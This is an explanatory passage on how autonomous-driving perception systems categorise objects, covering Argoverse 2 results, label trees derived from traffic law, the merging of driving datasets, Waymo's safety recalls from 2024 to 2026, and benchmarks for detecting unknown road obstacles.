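Argoverse 2 is a second driving dataset with a long list of labels. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* describes a test with 26 categories and distances up to 150 metres. The list includes strollers and wheelchairs but groups adults and children as "pedestrian", so it cannot be used to study confusion between the two. The most common class has 2,500 times as many annotations as the least common, compared with 1,670 times in nuScenes. The dataset came without a label tree, so Peri's team built one modelled on the nuScenes tree.

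These scores cover objects within 50 metres:

| Detector | Common | Medium | Rare | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, improved | 77.4 | 46.9 | 30.2 | 44.0 |
| With training on three levels | 79.0 | 50.3 | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| CCF | 81.8 | 52.0 | 37.6 | 49.9 |
| Best method of Ma and colleagues | 93.9 | 60.7 | 45.3 | 58.6 |

Training on the tree helped more on Argoverse 2, adding 3.0 points overall compared with 1.2 on nuScenes, but combining lidar with a strong image detector again helped much more. CenterPoint scored 30.2 on rare classes, far above its 3.5 on nuScenes. Ma and colleagues think this is because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. Their explanation fits the view that a shortage of images is the main problem, though the rare classes also differ between the datasets.

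Scores fall sharply at longer range. Vo and colleagues' camera-only detector, which covered the full 150 metres, had an average score of 25.9 across the 26 classes, 1.5 points higher than the model they built on.

### When does it matter if a child is called an adult?

The difference may not matter for avoiding a collision, since a car should not hit either. At Tempe, any label that led the software to expect a person crossing the road might have been enough to avoid the collision. The confusion matters if the car uses the label to decide how much room to leave or to predict how suddenly the person might run into the road. Neither Peri's nor Ma's team tested how detection errors affect a car's driving, so the size of the risk is unknown.

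A car that slows down only after recognising a child would often slow down too late. The best method scores 37.0 for children within 30 metres but 1.5 beyond that distance, where it still scores 63.9 for adults. Uber's software needed at least 29 metres to stop from 45 mph, so a car at that speed could already be too close by the time the label changed to "child". Treating every distant pedestrian as a possible child would avoid this problem, but the car would also drive more slowly around adults.

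Better detectors may not remove the need for such caution. Ma's team suggest that children are hard to identify because a small child near the camera can look like a tall adult further away. That may explain an image detector's errors, but not CenterPoint's score of 0.1, because lidar measures distance and height directly. That score is more likely due to the small number of children in the training data. The team's method also takes the image detector's label whenever the two detectors disagree, so it doesn't use the measured height to settle the disagreement.

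Detecting a stroller matters more than labeling it correctly, because a car that misclassifies it as an adult still registers that the space is occupied. Peri and colleagues note that an adult usually pushes the stroller, so detecting the adult might be sufficient, but that a stroller can also be unattended. Even when an adult is pushing it, the stroller enters the road first, and a box around the adult does not cover it.

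A car that mistakes a police officer directing traffic for another kind of pedestrian can avoid hitting the officer but still fail to obey the officer's signals. In one example from Ma's team, the lidar label for an officer was "adult" and the image detector's label was "construction worker", so the combined system's output was "construction worker". The standard ten-class test would count this as correct, because it groups adults, construction workers and police officers under "pedestrian".

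## Categories derived from traffic law

In 2023, Mori and colleagues proposed choosing the object categories for a car's software based on what a driver has to do. Under their approach, if the law requires different behaviour towards two objects, such as a police officer and another pedestrian, the software needs two categories. The proposal concerns the flat label set and the scoring that driving research shares with ImageNet. They did not train a model, so their work provides no evidence about ImageNet-trained weights.

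### From duties to categories

Mori and colleagues used the German road traffic code as an example and considered a light car with no special rights. They first listed every duty in the code and the objects it involves. Section 26, for instance, requires vehicles to let pedestrians cross the carriageway at a pedestrian crossing, which involves a crossing, a pedestrian and a carriageway. The driver has no duty towards the carriageway itself, but the car must perceive the carriageway to obey the rule, so the team recorded "perceive" as an implicit duty. Avoiding collisions is another implicit duty.

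They then used WordNet to pass duties down from general objects to specific ones, so every duty towards vehicles also applies to buses. They grouped objects with identical duties into one category. Each legal category is therefore a set of duties, with a name such as "bus" as shorthand.

In the last step, the team arranged the sets in a tree. The root is the empty set, for objects that involve no duties. They added the other sets in order of size, placing each one under the most specific set in the tree that it contains. In their example, where letters stand for duties, {A} goes under the root and {A, B} goes under {A}. {B, C} goes directly under the root, because the tree contains neither {B} nor {C}.

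The set of duties {A, B, C} could go under either {A, B} or {B, C}. In *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, a dissertation that expands on the paper, Mori (2024) uses Germany's catalogue of traffic penalties to choose between them. If breaking C carries a heavier penalty than breaking A, the new set goes under {B, C}. The rule compares the heaviest penalty in each candidate set, so as written it produces a tie whenever B, the shared duty, has the heaviest penalty.

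### Splitting by crash severity and appearance

The traffic code requires drivers to avoid collisions but does not rank them. A moose and a bird therefore have the same legal status, though hitting a moose is far more dangerous to the car's occupants. Mori and colleagues split such categories by how severe a crash would be, judging roughly from an object's size and rigidity whether it would injure someone. They then split the categories by whether the object might move erratically. They ranked severity higher because a car cannot avoid every collision.

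These criteria would sort four obstacles as follows:

| Obstacle | Legal duty | Injury likely in a crash? | Erratic movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moose | Avoid collision | Yes | Yes |
| Bird | Avoid collision | No | Yes |
| Tree | Avoid collision | Yes | No |
| Wall | Avoid collision | Yes | No |

The tree and the wall still share a category, although they look nothing alike. The team therefore added a final layer of categories based on appearance. These categories come from objects named in the traffic code and from the label sets of driving datasets. This layer makes the categories easier for annotators to apply and for detectors to learn.

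### How many categories does the law require?

| Source | Categories added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in the traffic code | 39 | 39 |
| Crash severity and erratic movement | 6 | 45 |
| Objects named in the traffic code | 55 | 100 |
| Driving datasets | 25 | 125 |

The 39 legal categories span seven levels of the tree, and the full 125 span nine. The 2023 paper's discussion section gives totals of 49 legal and safety categories and 100 based on perception, but its results add up to 45 and 80, and the dissertation confirms those figures.

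The paper compares its totals with the 23 detection classes of nuScenes and the 66 classes of Mapillary Vistas. Mapillary Vistas contains street photographs from around the world and is used for segmentation, in which software labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The tree has 125 categories, more than either dataset, but 25 of them came from datasets like these, and some overlap, such as "taxi" and "car". The 45 legal and safety categories are fewer than Mapillary's 66 classes.

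The choice of categories matters more than their number. Mori found little agreement between dataset labels and the upper levels of the tree of legal categories. About half of the legal categories have nothing to do with collisions, and many are places, such as areas where stopping is prohibited. A box drawn around such a place is not useful, so a car would need segmentation as well as object detection. The tree also leaves out individual traffic signs, which could add more than 300 categories.

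### Why a coarser label is seldom safe

Unlike the earlier fallback from "pedestrian" to "vulnerable road user", which kept a car cautious, falling back in the legal tree makes it less cautious, because a parent category's duties are always a subset of its child's. If an object belongs to the category with duties {A, B, C} and the software assigns it to the parent with duties {B, C}, the car omits duty A.

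To be cautious, the software would have to move down the tree and accept duties that might not apply. The choice is clear only where a category has a single legal subcategory, and Mori and colleagues found four such cases. They rejected the two involving motorways and built-up areas because a mistake there would give the car a badly wrong speed limit. The other two are the acceptable cases mentioned earlier. The team classed most other confusions as critical because they break a rule.

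This is a good argument against giving coarser answers about legal duties, but it treats every broken rule as critical. The penalties the team used to build the tree vary widely, and stopping in the wrong place is much less serious than hitting a cyclist. Counting both as critical repeats a weakness of ImageNet's scoring.

The car can also act without settling on one category. If the software cannot tell whether an object calls for duties {A, B} or {B, C}, the car can perform all three unless they conflict. For example, it can give way to a dim figure at a crossing that might be a pedestrian or a deer. This works with a flat list of labels if the software reports every plausible label, as in the earlier braking example. Duties do conflict if the software cannot tell a motorway from a town street, because no single speed suits both.

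### Limits of the legal tree

The categories cover what an object is but not its state or its relation to other objects. The team left out whether a light is flashing, whether a traffic light is red or green, and whether vehicles form a queue. A complete system would need these attributes alongside the category because, for example, a driver must stop at a red light but may go at a green one. ReImageNet needed its "rendition" mark for toy guns for much the same reason.

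The tree is also based on one country's law. Mori doubts that the categories would transfer directly to other countries, and does not know whether one set could cover several legal codes.

Nor do legal duties predict how objects will move, which is what Uber's software got wrong at Tempe.

Nobody has yet tested the categories in a car, so only arguments support the legal tree. For the dissertation, Mori tested other requirements, such as how accurately a car must locate objects, by checking whether detection errors changed the output of a network that predicts how people drive. Mori could not test the categories this way because no dataset has these labels and the network accepts only a few classes.

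### How driving datasets disagree

Developers usually take their categories from existing datasets, whose creators chose them separately. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares the road-image datasets Waymo (3 classes), Cityscapes (8) and nuImages (24). Waymo's "vehicle" covers five Cityscapes classes and nine nuImages classes. A "police vehicle" in nuImages could be a "car" or a "motorcycle" in Cityscapes, so neither list is simply a finer version of the other.

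Annotators also disagree about where an object ends. Cityscapes has separate boxes for a cyclist and the bicycle, while Waymo and nuImages have one box for both. In laser scans, the "cyclist" boxes in KITTI include the rider, but those in the Chinese dataset ONCE cover only the bicycle, according to *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023). The average box is 1.7 metres high in KITTI and 1.3 metres in ONCE. A detector trained on one dataset could find every cyclist in the other and still score lower because of the size of its boxes, as the German-trained car detector did in the United States.

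Anyone who trains on several datasets has to reconcile these differences. The usual solution is a shorter list of labels that fits every dataset, which helps training but can remove distinctions that the law requires.

### Merging into a few coarse labels

In *COLA*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023) reduced the labels of seven lidar datasets, 13 to 45 per dataset, to one set of seven: vehicle, person, driveable ground, other ground, structure, vegetation and object. They rejected keeping only the labels common to all the datasets, because the datasets define even buildings differently. Keeping every label would have made rare categories an even smaller share of the data.

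Their list puts zebra crossings and bus lanes under "driveable ground", so a car relying on it could not identify the crossings to which Section 26 applies. It also groups emergency vehicles with other vehicles, traffic lights with rubbish bins, and animals with people. Grouping animals with people removes one of Mori's basic distinctions, since drivers may have to yield to people but not to wild animals.

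In return, the models performed better on unfamiliar data. The team measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale of 0 to 100. Training a network on four datasets instead of one raised its score on laser scans from PandaSet, which was not used in training, from 42.8 to 62.5. Its score on SemanticKITTI, the original training dataset, fell from 81.9 to 75.1.

A network trained on coarse labels can still learn finer ones later. Sanchez and colleagues also pretrained networks on the coarse labels, then retrained them on SemanticKITTI's own 19 labels. This raised one network's score from 59.6 to 64.9 but lowered another's from 63.7 to 63.0.

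Soum-Fontez and colleagues used five labels for detection: small, medium and large vehicles, two-wheelers and pedestrians. Waymo's annotators had not separated cars from trucks and buses, so the team sorted Waymo's vehicles into three groups by volume. This preserves the size difference between a car and a bus but ignores function, so an ambulance and a delivery van of equal volume get the same label.

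The team trained a detector on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. With the same number of scans, it scored 38.2 mAP on ONCE, compared with 28.8 for the best detector trained on a single other dataset. The gain depended on a further step that pasted objects from one dataset's scans into another's. Without that step, merging the datasets gave a score of 28.6. On Waymo, the full method scored 6.4, compared with 13.0 for training on ONCE alone.

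Coarse lists are still in use. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving model released in September, merges nuScenes with a larger dataset, OpenScene, and uses seven detection classes: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, barrier, construction-zone sign and "generic object". Cars, trucks, trailers, buses and construction vehicles all become "vehicle", and motorcycles become "bicycle". Animals and debris become "generic object", so a deer and a fallen box get the same label. This is still an improvement on the standard nuScenes test, which ignores animals and debris.

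The table compares how the three short lists handle distinctions that matter in the legal tree.

| Distinction | Sanchez and colleagues | Soum-Fontez and colleagues | *Qwen-Drive-1.0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus or car | Lost | Kept, by size | Lost |
| Pedestrian or animal | Lost | No label for animals | Kept |
| Crossing or ordinary road | Lost | Not covered | Kept in a separate map |

Qwen-Drive also labels the space around the car, merging pavements, vegetation and buildings into "background", but its map output keeps separate labels for walkways and crossings. Its planner uses the model's internal features instead of the seven detection labels, so it may still respond differently to a bus and a car.

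### Keeping the detail

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach and merged six datasets into a list of 194 categories for a computer-vision contest, in which they came second. Only four of the datasets show driving, and one of those four comes from a video game. The other two datasets cover everyday scenes and building interiors.

They merged categories with identical definitions. If one category contained another, they kept the narrower one and created a new category for the rest of the broader one. If two categories partly overlapped, they split them into the overlap and the two remainders. For example, Cityscapes has one label for riders, while Mapillary Vistas has "bicyclist", "motorcyclist" and a label for other riders. The merged list keeps Mapillary's three labels. To get a probability for the Cityscapes rider label, the software adds up the probabilities of those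 three, much as the hierarchical classifiers did.

This merger preserves fine distinctions but discards the broader categories, including "rider". A Cityscapes picture labelled only "rider" has no exact match in the new list, although in a tree like YOLO9000's it could still train the general category. Some contradictions also remain. A banner on a building is labelled "banner" in Mapillary Vistas but "building" in Cityscapes, so the model learns two answers for the same thing. Liu and colleagues report that such conflicts substantially reduce accuracy, but that correcting the labels is expensive.

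Kennerlev and colleagues translate every dataset's labels into the list the developer wants, so no common list is needed. They first train a separate detector on each dataset and run it on the images from all the others. Another model then combines these predictions with the original human labels to produce new labels in the chosen list. In one Waymo image, it turned a single "cyclist" box into the separate rider and bicycle boxes that Cityscapes uses. On the three datasets with different lists, the method scored up to 4.2 points higher in average precision than semi-supervised training, in which a detector learns partly from its own predictions.

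The same method could in principle translate existing datasets into categories based on traffic law, but someone would first have to label a dataset with those categories, because the method needs some human-labeled examples.

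## Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

A driverless car can recognise an object correctly and still respond to it wrongly. The best public evidence of this comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and Waymo's reports describe what still goes wrong in a large fleet. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

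| Filed | Vehicles | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Cars misjudged how a pickup on tow would move | New software |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for school buses, then moved off too early | New software |
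| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final repair to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | New software and operating changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final repair to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after a police officer had stopped it | New software |

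The vehicle counts include every car with the affected software, not just the cars that made a mistake, so the tenfold rise mostly reflects the growth of the fleet. Recalled cars usually don't have to go to a garage. Waymo owns them all, and in the first four recalls it had finished installing new software before it filed.

In each case, the software may have missed an object, labelled it wrongly, or labelled it adequately and then responded badly. The repair depends on which error occurred. For example, more training pictures of school buses will not correct how a car responds to buses it already recognises.

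Waymo does not publish its software, and its six recall filings up to June 2026 either leave the cause blank or mark it "not reported". Any diagnosis must therefore be partly inferred from the stated defect and the repair. None of the filings attributes the defect to confusion between two categories, such as taking a pedestrian for a cyclist. That may be partly because a wrong label that doesn't change how a car drives wouldn't lead to a recall. The recalls are evidence about label sets and the rules attached to them, but not about ImageNet-trained weights, because the filings do not describe how Waymo trained its models.

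### A pickup on tow

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup's rearmost wheels turned to one side. The pickup travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo hit it from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

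Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the defect as an incorrect prediction of the towed pickup's motion. It mentions no detection or labelling error, so the software probably recognised a vehicle but may not have represented that a tow truck was pulling it. A backward-facing pickup moving under its own power will come towards the car behind it or turn the way its wheels point, but a towed pickup goes where the tow truck pulls it.

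A flat list of labels can't record that one vehicle is towing another, and the label tree that Mori and colleagues built from traffic law also leaves out such relations. With a "towed vehicle" label, the software could recognize that its usual predictions don't apply, but it would still need to know which vehicle is doing the towing. Extrapolating the pickup's recent movement might have worked without a new label, because the pickup stayed at its odd angle. Uber's software at Tempe also predicted movement badly when it relied on how an object of the type it had assigned would normally behave.

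The second collision points to a risk of running the same software in every car in a fleet. Two human drivers might have reacted differently to the same pickup, but both Waymos made the same mistake. Waymo updated the software in all its cars between 20 December and 12 January.

### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

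1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, the software rates the severity of a collision as well as recognising objects, a task that ImageNet's scoring does not test. Without such an estimate, a car would brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a boulder. But the car's safety then depends on the estimate being right. If the software gave hitting a pole a smaller penalty than braking, it would favour driving on even if it were certain that the pole was there.

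The perception error was therefore not necessarily a wrong label, since the software could have labelled the pole "pole" and still hit it. A danger-based hierarchy could have prevented the error only if the software recognised the pole and took the pole's severity from its group in the hierarchy.

Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added hard road edges to its maps. A car that stays on its side of a hard edge avoids the pole whatever label or damage score the software assigns. The map fix works only for permanent objects that a mapping team has recorded.

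### Chains and gates

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's collisions with stationary objects and soon cited seven collisions with chains or gates. Waymo later told the agency about nine more. The 16 collisions took place between December 2022 and December 2024 and injured nobody.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes 16 collisions with barriers to how the company's software detected the barriers or how it responded after detecting them, which covers almost every possible explanation. A thin chain across a driveway gives a laser scanner little to detect, so the cars may have missed some of the chains altogether. A closed gate is much larger, and a car that hit one may have detected it but misjudged what it was or whether it would open. The report doesn't give the number of collisions due to each cause.

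Waymo says the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. It installed the update between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The last reported collision happened during that period, on 11 December, and the filing does not record which software version the car was running.

### School buses as priority vehicles

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and drivers must stop and stay stopped. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus, or began to, and then drove on before the bus had turned off its signals.

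Waymo's cars are designed to stop for school buses, but also to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These two rules came into conflict in software that Waymo released in August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had this version by mid-September. It sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

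A perfect classifier would not have prevented this, because "school bus" was the right label and both rules applied to it. A label hierarchy could even contribute to such a fault. In a tree like Mori's, where duties pass down from a category to its subcategories, the car's duty not to impede priority vehicles would also apply to school buses. But the set of duties does not determine which one the car should obey when two conflict.

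After the repair, Waymo's cars prioritize staying still for a bus with active signals over getting out of its way. The company installed the repair between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The conflict between rules does not explain every case. Waymo's engineers found the conflict while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which implies that some cars had passed buses before the August release. The Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's inquiry may also have had another cause. A Waymo pulled out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, paused, then drove around the front of the bus and back along its left side, passing near students who were getting off.

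Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* If that is right, the car may have recognised a school bus without knowing that its signals were on. Mori's categories also leave out the bus's state. The other clues were that students were getting off on the side from which the car approached and that the bus had extended a crossing arm at its front.

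### Did the school bus repair work?

Rare faults like this are easy to miss in testing. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the cars met thousands of school buses a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Suppose the figure was 2,000 a week the previous autumn. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, so there would have been one for roughly every 1,200 buses. At that rate, a test with 500 buses would have about a two-in-three chance of missing the fault. The true violation rate was probably higher, because police do not cite every violation.

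Austin's school district had documented 19 violations when Waymo announced its recall, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By late January 2026 the district's count was 23. A spokesman told Blad that the violations had continued after the software update.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for an oncoming school bus in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

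The car responded correctly to the assistant's answer, but that answer was wrong. The software had already stopped the car and identified the key question, and the students would have been safe if the car had waited while it was uncertain. The assistant's task resembled that of the reviewers who check gun alerts. Five human drivers also passed the same bus while it was loading, four of them before the Waymo moved off.

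In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

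The fact that most violations came after the repair does not prove that it had little effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Suppose the fleet committed ten violations a month before the repair and three a month over nine school months afterwards. That would make 20 violations before and 27 after, so 57% would come after a repair that had cut the rate by 70%. The fleet was also growing, which would raise the later count.

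Still, the repair did not stop the violations, and Waymo's reply implies that citations continued for several months after it. The gap in citations since March is encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays. Citations also depend on cameras and police, whereas NHTSA is counting incidents. The agency plans to determine what caused the later cases. Some may have been unrelated to priority vehicles, and a repair to the rule for those vehicles could not have prevented the assistant's mistake in January.

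### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

This is the clearest example of a wrong consequence, because Waymo acknowledges that the car detected the hazard. Floodwater is a condition of the road surface and has no obvious outline for a detector to draw a box around, but the software still recognised it and even distinguished water that might be impassable from water in general. The car responded by slowing down, which would have suited a shallow puddle but not water that might be impassable.

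Waymo says the defect occurs only on faster roads. This may be because the software weighs the risk of entering floodwater against the risk of being hit from behind after stopping in fast traffic. Suppose entering deep water has a penalty of 100 and stopping has a penalty of 10. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 10%. If it drives on despite a real possibility of deep water, its software has either underestimated that chance or used the wrong value for one of the penalties. Waymo has not said how its software makes this choice.

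Waymo's interim repair avoided the choice by keeping cars away from places and weather where a fast road might flood. Waymo applied these limits on the day of the accident, using weather controls and changes to its maps. It was still developing the final repair when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, and the agency required it to file an amended report describing that repair.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

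In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one trip that month, said his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

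In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, so those were failures of perception. For the Bay Area, it leaves both explanations open. A car there could have recognised that the lane was closed but entered it to avoid something it rated as more dangerous, which would be a failure of decision-making rather than perception.

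A list of object labels is a poor way to represent a closed lane. A detector could label every cone correctly and a planner could avoid each one, but the car could still drive between two of them into the closed lane. The cones close the lane because they form a line, and software that treats each cone only as a small obstacle would miss this. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether that is what happened.

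The June repair addressed both of the causes Waymo had given. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down is useful when the label is uncertain, because it does little harm if there is no construction. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

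The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. A car that correctly labelled the vehicle ahead "police car" could still make this mistake if it treated the police as slow traffic, because the police signal drivers not to pass by the way they drive.

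California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall on 19 November. It had no final repair ready, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the cars had recognised the closed lanes, and therefore which half of the June repair fell short. But that repair was meant to address both likely causes and still failed, which suggests that the problem is broader than one missing category or one badly ranked rule.

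### A police officer out of sight

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

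The car recognized the officer's signal and obeyed it at first, although CenterPoint's very low score for police officers on nuScenes might suggest a worse result. It failed once the officer was out of view. AutoSpies suggests that the car "forgot" the instruction, which is plausible. Alternatively, the software may have retained the instruction but let the clear intersection override it, much as the rule about priority vehicles overrode the rule about school buses.

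Either way, a correct label was not enough, because a label only describes what the sensors detect at a given moment. An officer's instruction remains in force until the officer changes it, so the car needs to store the instruction separately from its detection of the officer.

Waymo began sending out the repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Neither press account specifies whether the software now keeps signals in memory for longer or gives them more weight.

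### Waymo's safety record

Despite these failures, the available evidence suggests that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. In the best-known comparison, from December 2025, Waymo itself reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. According to NPR, independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. By autumn 2026, according to Rivers, Waymo was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

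The recalls and these figures mostly concern different events, so they do not contradict each other. Waymo reported no injuries in the six filings up to June 2026, and a crash rate does not include a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The figures may also be of little use for judging freeway safety. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and the company expanded freeway driving to San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles that year, so most of the early distance was presumably on city streets.

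Waymo argued in its school bus filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This is a reasonable point about severity, but detection helps only once a person is in view. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but it still hit her, causing minor injuries.

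The company's model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car's energy of motion rises with the square of its speed, so at 14 mph it would have carried more than five times as much energy as at 6 mph:

$$\left(\frac{14}{6}\right)^2\approx5.4$$

If the estimate is right, the software made the crash much less dangerous. But the estimate assumes that a human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph. Blad reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a driver who slowed down on seeing the guard might have stopped in time. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

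## Objects with no label

A ladder that falls off a van onto a motorway fits none of the ten classes in the standard nuScenes test. A detector limited to those classes must either misname the ladder or report nothing. Researchers have tried flagging objects that fit no known class, predicting which parts of space are occupied without naming the contents, and replacing the list with free text. Their experiments test the flat label set and the scoring, but provide little evidence about ImageNet-trained weights.

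### Scoring how poorly an object fits

Unknown-object detection usually starts with segmentation software, which gives each pixel a probability for every known class. The simplest "unknown" score is what remains after subtracting the highest probability from 1:

$$S=1-\max_k p_k$$

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) uses this score to pick out suspicious parts of an image, which a later stage of the detector examines. If the probabilities of car, bicycle and pedestrian are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, $S$ is 0.53, well above the threshold of 0.1.

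The method fails when the classifier is confident about a kind of object it was not trained on. Suppose the raw scores are −8 for "car" and −12 for each of the other two classes, all low because the object hardly resembles any class. Softmax still gives "car" a probability of 0.96, so $S$ is only 0.04. Flagging pixels whose highest raw score is low would catch this object, but raw scores are an unreliable sign that an object is unfamiliar.

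Some methods use more than the classifier's output. Image resynthesis redraws the picture and looks for places where the copy differs from the original, on the assumption that a model redraws familiar objects more accurately. Maximised entropy trains the network on extra pictures of objects outside its list, so that it spreads its probabilities over many classes when shown one.

### Three road benchmarks

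*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset of small hazards and lost cargo on the road. The team, mostly from Daimler, placed 37 types of object, including a pallet and a football, in 13 street settings and annotated 2,104 video frames. Nine of the objects appear only in the test set. The annotations separate hazards from harmless objects, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023).

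*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) combined Lost and Found images with artificial ones. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), Chan, Lis and colleagues wanted real images with more variety. They also objected that Lost and Found counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in Cityscapes, the dataset most of these networks train on.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. The anomaly track contains 100 photographs from the web showing 26 kinds of object that fit none of Cityscapes' 19 classes, such as animals and unusual vehicles. The obstacle track contains 327 photographs and covers anything on the road ahead, whether or not it fits a class, so there is no need to decide whether a van is a kind of car. The organisers keep the correct answers private and score entries themselves.

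The benchmark computes average precision (AP) over pixels instead of objects. A second measure, FPR95, is the percentage of ordinary pixels that the software flags by mistake when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unknown pixels. A lower FPR95 is better. The first three rows of the table come from the 2021 paper and the others from Mu and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
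|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

The softmax score did badly in 2021, especially on the anomaly track. Unknown objects cover about 14% of the scored pixels on that track, so random scores would reach an AP of about 14%. On the obstacle track they cover about 0.3%, which makes the later results more impressive. At an FPR95 of 0.07%, software that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels wrongly flags about 700 of every million ordinary road pixels.

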